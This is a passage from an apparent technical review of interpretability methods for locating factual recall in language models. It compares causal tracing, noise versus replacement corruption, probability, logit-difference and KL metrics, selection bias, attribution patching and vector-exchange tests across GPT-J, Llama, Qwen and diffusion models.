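Some of the relation's apparent effect arises because blocking the first token of a prompt does a lot of damage in these models, whatever the word is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token connected, the greatest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. Blocking the relation over layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J then caused a drop of less than 5%, compared with about 20% before. The two peaks stayed in the same order. In prompts that begin with the relation, its effect was larger and extended over all the layers, which Geva and colleagues attribute to the same first-token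 bias. This bias may also have contributed to the blurred stages that Wang and colleagues saw in relation-first prompts.

### What gathers at the subject token

To find out what information the last position receives from the subject, Geva and colleagues converted the state at the subject's last token into a ranking of words. They measured what share of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average embedding of the subject's tokens. Deleting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at this token reduced the share by about 88%, while deleting attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. So the early MLPs seem to add facts about the subject, whether or not they are needed to complete the prompt.

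In the last step, the model picks out one of these facts. At least one attention layer's contribution to the last position had the final answer as its top word in 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 XL and 76.7% for GPT-J. For MLPs, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. The answer's average rank in the subject state was about 1,000, so attention wasn't simply passing on that state's most prominent word. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from reading the subject tokens, the attention figure for GPT-2 XL fell from 68.2% to 30.2%. The parameters of individual attention heads also often link subjects directly to their attributes, such as "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 XL, at least one head contained the relevant link in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer.

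In this account, the MLPs at the subject token collect many attributes, the relation reaches the last position, and attention uses the relation to extract the matching attribute. This fits the layer ranges in the table well, but it makes Wang and Xu's comparison with a function less exact. If the state at "France" in layer 12 already contains many attributes of France, including "Paris", then it is more than the function's input, because part of the lookup has happened before the relation is used. A high SES can't distinguish a state that only identifies France from one that also contains its attributes.

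Converting a middle-layer state into words uses an output layer built for the top layer, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only approximate, especially in the early layers. The extraction step accounts for roughly 70% of predictions, so the rest may arise in another way.

### Relation-focused tracing

Liu and colleagues instead added noise to the relation and found a strong effect at the "last relation token". That token also ended the prompt, so Wang and Xu would call it the final token. The result therefore agrees better with the 2024 study of the last position than with Wang and Xu's findings.

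Averaged over layers, the effect was 3.15% in GPT-J, larger than in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.06% in Llama-2, compared with 0.01% to 0.02% elsewhere in the prompt. The positions rank in the same order in Llama-2 as in the other models, but the effect is too small to show much about where Llama-2 handles relations.

Liu and colleagues were surprised that the words before the subject, such as "The mother tongue language of", had almost no effect (0.01% to 0.03%). Wang and Xu, by contrast, found high relation scores on the relation words even when they came before the subject. The difference is probably due to the method. Liu and colleagues restored only the output of an MLP or an attention layer, which is a small part of the hidden state, and they averaged over all layers, including those where an effect was unlikely. Also, unlike a single-word relation such as "capital", a relation phrase like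 this one covers several words, so restoring one of them leaves noise on the others.

Liu and colleagues then converted the final token's state into words, as Geva and colleagues had done for the subject. For each relation, they collected 200 possible answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The share of these answers among the top 50 words in GPT-2 XL rose up to layer 36 and then levelled off. Deleting MLP outputs at this token reduced the share much more than deleting attention outputs did. They conclude that the model gathers possible answers to the relation at the last token and extracts the object from them.

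This differs from Geva and colleagues' account, in which the answer comes from the subject's attributes. Both accounts could be partly right. The relation might make capitals more likely and the subject might make French things more likely, with both raising the probability of "Paris". Word rankings alone can't show how much each contributes, because "Paris" would rise to the top under either account.

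Knowledge edits compare the two positions more directly. The standard method, ROME, changes an MLP using its input at the last subject token. After such edits, GPT-2 XL passed only 41.1% of tests on other facts about the same subject. Liu and colleagues instead edited the layer-36 MLP using its input at the final token. Without added protection for other subjects, this raised the figure to 86.9%, but it damaged facts with the same relation and a different subject. The model passed only 35.1% of those tests, compared with 76.0% under ROME. We'd expect this pattern if the MLP's input mainly identifies the subject at the last subject token and the relation at the final token. With a constraint that protects other subjects, the model passed 78.5% of the same-subject tests and 68.6% of the same-relation tests after final-token edits.

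### Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides maps for two newer instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When noise is added to the subject, both models have an early site at the last subject token, mainly due to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly due to attention in the upper layers. Meng and colleagues had found the same two sites in GPT-2 XL. The experiment didn't add noise to the relation, so it doesn't show whether the relation ranges also carry over to these models.

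The paper mainly aimed to compare these models with masked diffusion language models, which start with masked slots and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Their attention runs in both directions, so each token's hidden state can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The state at "France" in "Given France, its capital is" can therefore contain information about the request for a capital, which is impossible in Llama or Mistral.

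The researchers paired Llama-3-8B with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with the diffusion model Dream-7B, which was trained starting from Qwen2.5's weights. They added noise to the subject in the same way for all four models. For the diffusion models, they measured the answer's probability at the first masked slot. The early site appeared at the last subject token in every model but was much weaker in the diffusion models. The table gives the largest average share of the lost probability recovered by restoring a hidden state at this site. It splits each model's facts into thirds by the model's confidence on the intact prompt.

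| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

Differences in confidence don't explain the gap. Among facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak was between 18% and 57% of Llama's, and Dream's was between 41% and 72% of Qwen's. The paper concludes that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. That is plausible, but attention in both directions could also weaken the effect of restoring a single state, because noise on the subject reaches every other token in the prompt, including earlier ones, and the restored token continues to attend to all of them.

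The early site is in the same location but has different contents. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* examined what the subject tokens hold in LLaDA by masking the subject instead of adding noise. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, restoring the attention output of layer 0 at the subject tokens recovered 0.238. The researchers then restricted what the subject tokens could attend to in that layer. 84% of this effect remained when they could attend only to the relation's wording, compared with 21% when they could attend only to other subject tokens. So the first layer already brings the relation into the subject's position.

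The MLPs in layers 1 to 8 appear to look up the fact from this combined state. Restoring only their outputs recovered 0.781, and adding the layer-0 attention output raised this to 0.943. No single MLP among them recovered more than about 0.03, so the lookup depends on several layers.

The answer reaches the masked slot much later in LLaDA. In layers 1 to 24, restoring the subject tokens recovered 0.7 to 0.9, while restoring the masked slot recovered almost nothing. The two curves crossed between layers 25 and 28. In the Llama-2 and Mistral maps, the equivalent change happens around layer 15, in networks of the same depth. The corruption methods differ, so the exact size of the gap means little, but ten layers is too large a difference to ignore.

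To test whether the information stays at the subject tokens that long, the researchers restored layers 0 to 8 there while holding layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values. Recovery fell from 0.946 to 0.019. Restoring the later layers worked equally well whether or not the early ones remained corrupted. The later states therefore pass on what the early layers retrieved rather than retrieving the fact again.

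These recovery values are far higher than LLaDA's 17% to 31% in the table above, probably because this experiment restored the whole subject span, while the other restored only its last token. High recovery is expected in the lowest layers, where restoring every subject token undoes the corruption, so the more notable result is how many layers it stays high for.

Dream-7B showed a similar sequence, with strong attention effects at the subject in layers 0 to 5 and at the masked slot only near the top. The researchers also reversed the task in LLaDA by masking the subject and leaving the object visible. The object's position then behaved as the subject's had, recovering more than 0.9 in the early layers. The location of the high-scoring states therefore depends on which entity the prompt supplies, not on whether that entity is the subject of the triple.

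For LLaDA and Dream, the label "subject vector" would be misleading even in the early layers, because the state combines the subject with the relation almost from the start. Wang and Xu could keep the relation out of the states at "France" by placing "France" first, but changing the word order would not separate the subject from the relation in these models.

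## How corruption, metric and cut-off change the selection

Wang and Xu selected their subject, relation and object vectors by corrupting prompts with noise, measuring effects as changes in probability, and treating scores above 0.05 as high. Other researchers make these choices differently, and changing any of them can change which hidden states are selected, even with the same model and facts.

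### Noise or a different subject

Researchers can replace the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, where the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, one pair is about the sports that Honus Wagner and Don Shula professionally play (baseball and football). They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, several neighbouring layers at a time.

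The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, close to where Meng and colleagues had found theirs, but hardly any peak with replacement. The noise peak was two to five times higher than the replacement peak, depending on the number of layers restored together, and the difference appeared in both probabilities and logit differences.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts a network's normal workings by giving it inputs unlike any in its training. They tested GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy a name to the end of the prompt. On intact prompts, their attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads still worked normally but switched to "John", which was now the right answer. When they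 added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads' attention was 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". The noise had removed the information about which name was repeated, but it had also stopped the heads from attending mainly to one name.

This damage limited how much a patch could restore. Restoring the clean values of the heads that normally steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference under replacement, but only about half of it under noise.

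Noise made the restored components look less important in this task but more important in factual recall. Unnatural inputs may explain why the two methods disagree, but they don't explain the direction of the disagreement. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise peak is illusory or inflated. In GPT-J, they found that replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction, and that the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

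Part of the gap in factual recall may come from what the corrupted run still contains. Replacement gives the model a complete but wrong subject, which raises the probability of "Rome", and the restored MLP outputs have to counteract this. The corrupted prompt also still concerns a famous landmark, so supplying that information does not add to the patch's measured effect. Noise removes more information about the subject and introduces less conflicting information.

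Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, and noise when there is no similar word with the same number of tokens. Researchers could also use replacement to compute the knowledge-encoding scores. For the prompt "Given France, its capital is", they could change "France" to "Japan" for SES, "capital" to "currency" for RES, and both for OES. They could then check whether the boundary still falls around layer 14.

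### How much noise

The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can sometimes still answer correctly, in which case there is nothing for a patch to restore.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* tested four noise levels on the same 128 facts in Qwen3-30B, each time restoring the contribution of the same expert in layer 44. The table shows how far the noise lowered the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers, how much of that drop this restoration recovered, and, in the last column, the ratio of the two.

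| Noise, in standard deviations of the embeddings | Drop caused by noise | Restored by the expert | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

The raw effect grew almost fivefold between the weakest and the strongest noise, while the share hardly changed. With a cut-off of 0.25 on the raw effect, this expert would fail at one standard deviation and pass at the other three levels. A cut-off on the share would give the same result at all four levels. Wang and Xu apply their cut-off to raw scores, so their selection depends on their noise level of five standard deviations. Dividing by the drop might not work as well for probabilities, because they don't respond evenly to changes in the logits.

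### The same patch on different scales

The three most common metrics compare the patched run with the corrupted run in different ways. Write $r$ for the right answer and $\text{LD}$ for the logit difference. The subscripts $\text{cl}$, $*$ and $\text{pt}$ stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The effect of a patch is then

$$P_{\text{pt}}(r) - P_*(r)$$

in probability,

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \text{LD}_*}{\text{LD}_{\text{cl}} - \text{LD}_*}$$

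in logit difference, as a share of the full drop, and

$$D(P_{\text{cl}} \,\|\, P_*) - D(P_{\text{cl}} \,\|\, P_{\text{pt}}), \qquad D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

in KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary.

Whether a state passes a cut-off can depend on the scale used to measure its effect. Suppose that restoring a state adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" and changes no other logit. If the probability of "Paris" in the corrupted run is 0.005, it rises to 0.036, a gain of 0.031. If it is 0.40, it rises to 0.83, a gain of 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.05 on the probability gain, the state passes only in the second case, although the logit gain is the same in both.

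The table gives the logit increase that a state needs in order to score 0.05, again assuming that the other logits stay the same.

| Corrupted probability | Logit increase needed for a score of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.45 |
| 0.01 | 1.84 |
| 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 |

This matters when comparing SES, RES and OES, because each starts from a different corrupted probability (0.04, 0.10 and 0.01 in the earlier invented example). A state that adds 1 to the logit in every case would count as high on SES and RES but not on OES. The probability scale makes OES, already the strictest of the three, even stricter. If the corruption leaves the right answer with a probability above 0.95, no state can count as high.

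The metric can also change which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at all positions and divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 in probability but 0.77 in logit difference, meaning that the middle tokens had the larger total effect under the second metric. With replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, so their emphasis on the last subject token partly reflects their choice of metric.

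The choice of metric can also change the layer at which a researcher sees a sudden jump. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several metrics for a patching experiment in GPT-2 Medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, while its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. The boundary between layers 14 and 15 in Wang and Xu's maps also comes from probabilities, so it may look sharper than the underlying change in logits.

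### What each metric misses

Because a probability cannot fall below zero, the probability metric can miss components that work against the right answer. In the "John and Mary" task, two attention heads in GPT-2 Small are known to lower the probability of the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. But the right name's probability after corruption was only 0.03, so a head had to remove nearly all of it to be detected. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed, although the logit difference detected it. When they replaced all the names, the corrupted probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads. SES, RES and OES have the same problem whenever the noise pushes the right answer's probability close to zero.

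Logit difference has a different weakness, because it rises if the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. The corrupted model often favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* did this for the layer-44 expert. Patching the expert raised the right answer's logit by 0.394 and lowered the wrong answer's by 0.069, so most of the effect came from the right answer. But the right answer did not become the model's top choice for any of the 128 facts, so the expert would have scored zero if the metric had been accuracy.

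Researchers also have to choose which wrong answer to use. With replacement, they can use "Rome", the answer to the Colosseum prompt. Adding noise doesn't supply a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the paired prompt.

KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison and detects changes in either direction, but it also responds to changes unrelated to the fact. Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" 0.80, "Lyon" 0.15 and "Tokyo" 0.05, while the patched run gives 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The probability of "Paris" is fully restored, but the KL divergence from the clean run is still 0.11 because the other two words have swapped probabilities. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

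Once the patched run is finished, calculating several metrics takes almost no extra compute. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing this and, if the results conflict, trusting the logit difference most. A transformer builds its output by adding its components' contributions, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but not to a probability.

### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring MLPs together because restoring single ones had little effect. To see how this changes the results, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP in GPT-2 XL separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared these sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for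 five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers was fairly weak.

They suggest that joint restoration keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers jointly carry out a computation that none can do alone. Measuring the effect in probability probably also contributes. If two MLPs each add 1 to the logit and the corrupted probability is 0.03, restoring either one raises the probability by 0.048, while restoring both raises it by 0.156. That is 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, although neither MLP affects the other. However, joint restoration typically gave a higher peak with logit differences too, so the probability scale can't fully explain the result.

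Wide windows also limit how precisely an experiment can locate knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patched between pairs of factual prompts in blocks of eight layers for Llama and nine for Qwen. This divides a 32-layer Llama model into four blocks, too few to distinguish Wang and Xu's range for relation vectors from their range for subject vectors.

SES, RES and OES don't need windows. A hidden state accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, so restoring just one hidden state can have a strong effect.

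### The best of many candidates

A sweep over a six-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 192 scores, and each has some random error from the noise and the choice of facts. The state with the highest score is likely to be one whose error happened to be positive, so its score will tend to be lower in a repeat of the experiment. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this bias in a different setting, where a model chooses among proposed changes to itself. If the candidates have no error in common, the best of $K$ overstates its true effect by an average of

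$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

For $K = 192$, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.73. If no state has a real effect and the scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best state will score about 0.055 on average, enough to pass Wang and Xu's cut-off. If half of the variance is real, half of the best state's lead over the average is still due to chance. These figures assume independent errors. The errors of neighbouring states are correlated, which reduces the effective number of candidates and therefore the bias.

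Wang and Xu's three groups are unlikely to be due to chance, because they cover long unbroken runs of layers and recur in two models and two word orders. Chance could more easily affect the groups' exact boundaries, or which state ranks highest for a single fact.

The usual remedy is to select on some facts and measure on others. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* collected 256 facts for each of two models, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral-8x7B, and split them in half. The researchers used one half to find the layer where restoring the combined output of all the experts at the prompt's last token had the strongest effect, then measured that layer's effect on the other half.

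In Qwen3, the selected layer, 44, also raised the logit difference most on the new facts, by 0.901, compared with 0.592 for the runner-up, layer 42. In Mixtral, the selected layer, 19, raised it by 0.457, slightly less than layer 21 at 0.496. Layer 19 therefore has an effect, but there is little reason to single it out from its neighbours.

To measure how much selection inflated the effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with looser criteria and 512 facts per model, using 256 of them to select a layer. For Qwen3, the selected layer's effect was 0.846 on those facts and 0.833 on the other 256. For Mixtral, it rose from 0.421 to 0.454. The bias was evidently small when selecting among 48 or 32 layers with 256 facts, but it would be larger in a search over thousands of components with a few dozen facts.

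Within the selected layer, they chose an expert from those active for at least 64 of the 128 selection facts, so that one or two lucky cases could not determine the choice. They then compared its effect on the new facts with that of other active experts in the same layer. Qwen3's expert had a larger effect than the others by 0.400, and a larger effect than a closely matched expert by 0.188 when they scaled both patches to equal length. Mixtral's expert had a positive effect of 0.099, but the others had a larger effect by 0.175. Without this comparison, the positive effect could have been mistaken for evidence that Mixtral's expert had a special role.

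Qwen3's expert also ranked first in all 25 combinations of how the researchers split the facts and how often they required an expert to be active. It ranked first again when they left entire types of relation out of the selection and tested on those. This is a stronger check than a random split, which puts facts about the same relation, such as people's native languages, in both halves.

Testing on new facts does not remove every bias. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that choosing a site by the effect of an intervention biases a later test of whether that site is specific. A site that influences many things at once will often have a large effect on the answer, on new prompts as well as the original ones. Choosing the site where a probe reads the information best led to layer 3 in that paper. Such a rule will tend to favour early layers near the relevant token, regardless of where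 the model uses the information.

### Searches that change as they go

Researchers often check results during an experiment and stop when they look convincing, or concentrate on cases where their explanation seems to fail. Either practice makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid under both practices, for any score between 0 and 1.

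The starting point is a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality. For a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, the average score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. For 168 facts and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 0.105. To allow for checking after every test, Asiaee divides the 5% risk of error over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 168 facts to 0.21. Researchers who scan many components must divide the risk among those as well. For 192 hidden states and a single check at the end, the margin would be 0.16. All three margins are much wider than Wang and Xu's cut-off of 0.05.

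These margins are so wide because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little the scores may vary. Asiaee's tighter method is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the initial stake. The method rules out any value against which the gambler reaches that amount. In GPT-2 Small, it needed 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for the Hoeffding version, to establish that 13 attention heads restored at least 90% of the logit difference in the "John and Mary" task.

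When researchers deliberately test suspected failures more often, the simple average of their results no longer estimates the average across all hidden states. Suppose nine of ten hidden states recover 0.8 and one recovers 0.2, so the correct average is 0.74. If researchers pick a state at random 70% of the time and choose the weak one the other 30%, the weak state makes up 37% of the tests, and the simple average falls to about 0.58.

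Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each score by the state's intended share of the tests divided by its actual share. The weak state gets a weight of 0.1/0.37 = 0.27 and each of the others 0.1/0.07 = 1.43, which brings the average back to 0.74. Because some of the tests always follow the intended distribution, no weight can become very large.

The gain is in validity more than in speed. In Asiaee's comparison of sampling methods on a small image classifier, plain random sampling needed the fewest tests at the median, both to confirm a high score and to rule one out. The intervals also apply only to the chosen metric and corruption, so they can show that a state's score is above 0.05, but not that probability was the right scale or noise the right corruption.

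### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces hundreds of patched runs with an estimate. Let $a$ be a hidden state in the corrupted run, $a + \delta$ its clean counterpart, and $M$ the metric as a function of that state, with everything before it left as it is. The exact effect of the patch has the Taylor expansion

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

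where $\nabla M$ is the gradient at $a$, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and $\Phi$ collects all the higher terms. Attribution patching keeps only $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every hidden state, so a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass provide estimates for all 192 states.

The estimate is exact if the metric changes in a straight line as the state moves from its corrupted to its clean value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They add the second-order term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ and use it to define a reliability score,

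$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

which compares the size of the correction with the size of the estimate. A value near zero suggests that the estimate is trustworthy, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself. For large patches, they divide the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$ into $K$ equal steps and correct each one separately. In theory, this reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

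In the earlier example, a patch adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". With probability as the metric, the first derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$ and the second is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. If the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.04, the first-order estimate of the patch's effect is 0.04 × 0.96 × 2 = 0.077, and the second-order correction adds 0.071.

| Corrupted probability | Exact effect | First-order estimate | With correction | Corrected in two steps | $\tilde{R}$ |
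|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.195 | 0.077 | 0.147 | 0.184 | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.576 | 0.460 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the estimate captures less than half of the effect, the correction removes most of the error, and taking two steps cuts the remaining error to about a quarter. In the second row, the estimate is close and the correction makes it worse. The curve is still getting steeper at a probability of 0.40, so the correction adds to the estimate, but the curve soon flattens as the probability approaches 1. With logit difference as the metric, the first-order estimate would be exact in both rows.

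### How well the correction works

In a real network, most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature from these later layers was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own curvature and almost unrelated to it. Corrections based on the component alone gave errors above 750%. They capture the whole network's curvature by computing the gradient, multiplying it by $\delta$, and differentiating the result again. This avoids computing all of $H$, which has almost 17 million entries for a state of 4,096 numbers.

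They tested the method on several models and tasks. The table shows the results for factual recall, where they corrupted the prompt by replacing its third token with a random one and measured the log-probability of the right answer. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model | First-order estimate | With correction | Corrected in five steps |
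|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked much better on other tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B and prompts like the one about John and Mary, one step reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and five steps reduced it to 3.5%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, one step overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. Factual recall started with larger errors in every model and improved least in nearly all of them. Whole hidden states may well be harder to estimate than the attention heads and other components in these tests, since replacing a whole state changes more of what the later layers receive.

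Errors of this size can change a selection. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect in the "John and Mary" task, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who ran exact patches only on the top 20 estimates would have missed it. The head's reliability score of 1.32 clearly indicated a poor estimate, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. The score was less helpful in Pythia-410M, where flagging every component above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

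Correcting a flagged component takes one forward and two backward passes, whereas an exact patch takes one forward pass. Running the patches therefore seems simpler for a short list of doubtful hidden states.

On a single prompt, the errors in attribution patching estimates have the same sign for many components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) therefore patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to all the unmeasured estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

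The gain was larger for effects averaged over many prompts, as in most maps of factual recall. Attribution patching's error for a given component tends to be similar across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured each component's average error on a few prompts and added it to the average estimate for the rest. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this cut the error on factual completion by 75% to 79%. They project that the method will save as much computation as the exact measurements use within a few thousand prompts, many more than the 168 country–capital facts that Wang and Xu kept for Llama.

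## Testing subject, relation and object vectors by exchange

A knowledge-encoding score measures how much a hidden state helps after researchers have damaged its prompt, but not what the same state does in an intact prompt about something else. If the states at "Japan" supply the subject and little more, writing them over the states at "France" should turn a question about France's capital into one about Japan's. Wang and Xu tested predictions like this by exchanging vectors between two intact prompts, a method they call counter-knowledge testing.

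Exchanging vectors is a form of activation patching that *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls an interchange intervention. Unlike adding noise, it inserts a value that the model does produce, though perhaps never alongside the rest of the prompt.

### One pair of prompts

Suppose the source prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reference prompt is "The currency of Japan is". The researchers run the model on the source prompt and replace some of its hidden states with states saved from the reference prompt.

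| Exchanged vectors | Fact the model should now complete | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | capital of France | Paris |
| Subject | capital of Japan | Tokyo |
| Relation | currency of France | euro |
| Object | currency of Japan | yen |
| Subject and relation | currency of Japan | yen |

Using "currency" in the reference prompt helps distinguish a successful subject exchange from a copied answer. If the reference prompt were "The capital of Japan is", the state at "Japan" might already contain "Tokyo", and copying it would look like a successful exchange. With the currency prompt, a copied answer would be "yen", which counts as a failure. The relation exchange has the same safeguard because its expected answer, "euro", is not the answer to either prompt. The other two exchanges lack this safeguard because their expected answer is also the answer to the reference prompt.

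The safeguard only rules out copying the reference prompt's own answer. The state at "Japan" may still contain "Tokyo" among many other attributes, and neither a successful exchange nor a high SES can rule this out.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives such tests a general form. Researchers write down a simple causal model $H$ of how the network $N$ solves a task, and pair a variable $X$ in $H$ with some part $\Pi$ of the network's hidden states. For a set $D$ of source inputs $b$ and reference inputs $c$, the interchange accuracy is

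$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\big[\,H_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one and 30 + 47 does not. If the carry in the first sum takes its value from the second, $H$ gives 32 instead of 42. The network should also give 32 if researchers have correctly located its carry.

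For facts, $H$ is a function that takes a subject and a relation and returns the object. Wang and Xu count a subject exchange as successful if the model's prediction after the exchange matches the model's own prediction for "The capital of Japan is". They also compare the probability of the answer in these two runs.

### From the last token to the whole span

Subjects and relations vary in length, so the two prompts often don't line up token by token. Wang and Xu take only the state at the last token of the reference subject and write it over the state at every token of the source subject. If the source subject is "Costa Rica" and the reference subject is "Japan", the vector from "Japan" replaces those at both "Costa" and "Rica". They do the same for relations. For the object, they exchange the state at the last token of the whole prompt.

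Using only the last token of a name works for prompts of any length, but it discards whatever the earlier tokens contribute. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) moved the changes that a new name causes from one prompt to another. Their average error in predicting shifts in log-probability fell by 0.30 to 0.49, depending on the model, when each token of the name received its own change instead of the last token's.

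Wang and Xu don't make it entirely clear which vectors they used for their main accuracy figures. In a footnote they describe a mean over the corresponding token positions, but in the appendix they describe taking only the last token. They also don't say whether they overwrote all the layers in a range at once, although their wording suggests they did.

### Accuracy by relation

The table gives the interchange accuracies in percent. The first number in each cell is for prompts like "The capital of France is", and the second is for prompts like "Given France, its capital is".

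| Type of fact | Subject | Relation | Object | Subject and relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country–capital | 97.1 / 96.5 | 93.6 / 94.8 | 100 / 100 | 91.1 / 92.7 |
| Food–country | 96.4 / 97.1 | 93.5 / 93.2 | 100 / 100 | 92.5 / 91.8 |
| Company–headquarters | 93.6 / 96.6 | 93.1 / 93.9 | 99.4 / 99.5 | 91.3 / 88.5 |
| Product–company | 92.4 / 97.3 | 92.9 / 94.8 | 99.1 / 99.3 | 89.2 / 89.2 |
| Landmark–country | 93.8 / 95.9 | 92.3 / 93.4 | 100 / 100 | 91.7 / 90.8 |
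| Fruit–colour | 94.1 / 95.3 | 93.7 / 94.9 | 100 / 100 | 92.5 / 91.4 |

Some of these rows depend on very few facts. Wang and Xu kept 22 food–country facts for Mistral and 24 for Llama, so if each fact were tested once, one failure would lower the score by more than four percentage points. A figure such as 96.4% must therefore come from pairing each fact with several others, and those pairings aren't independent.

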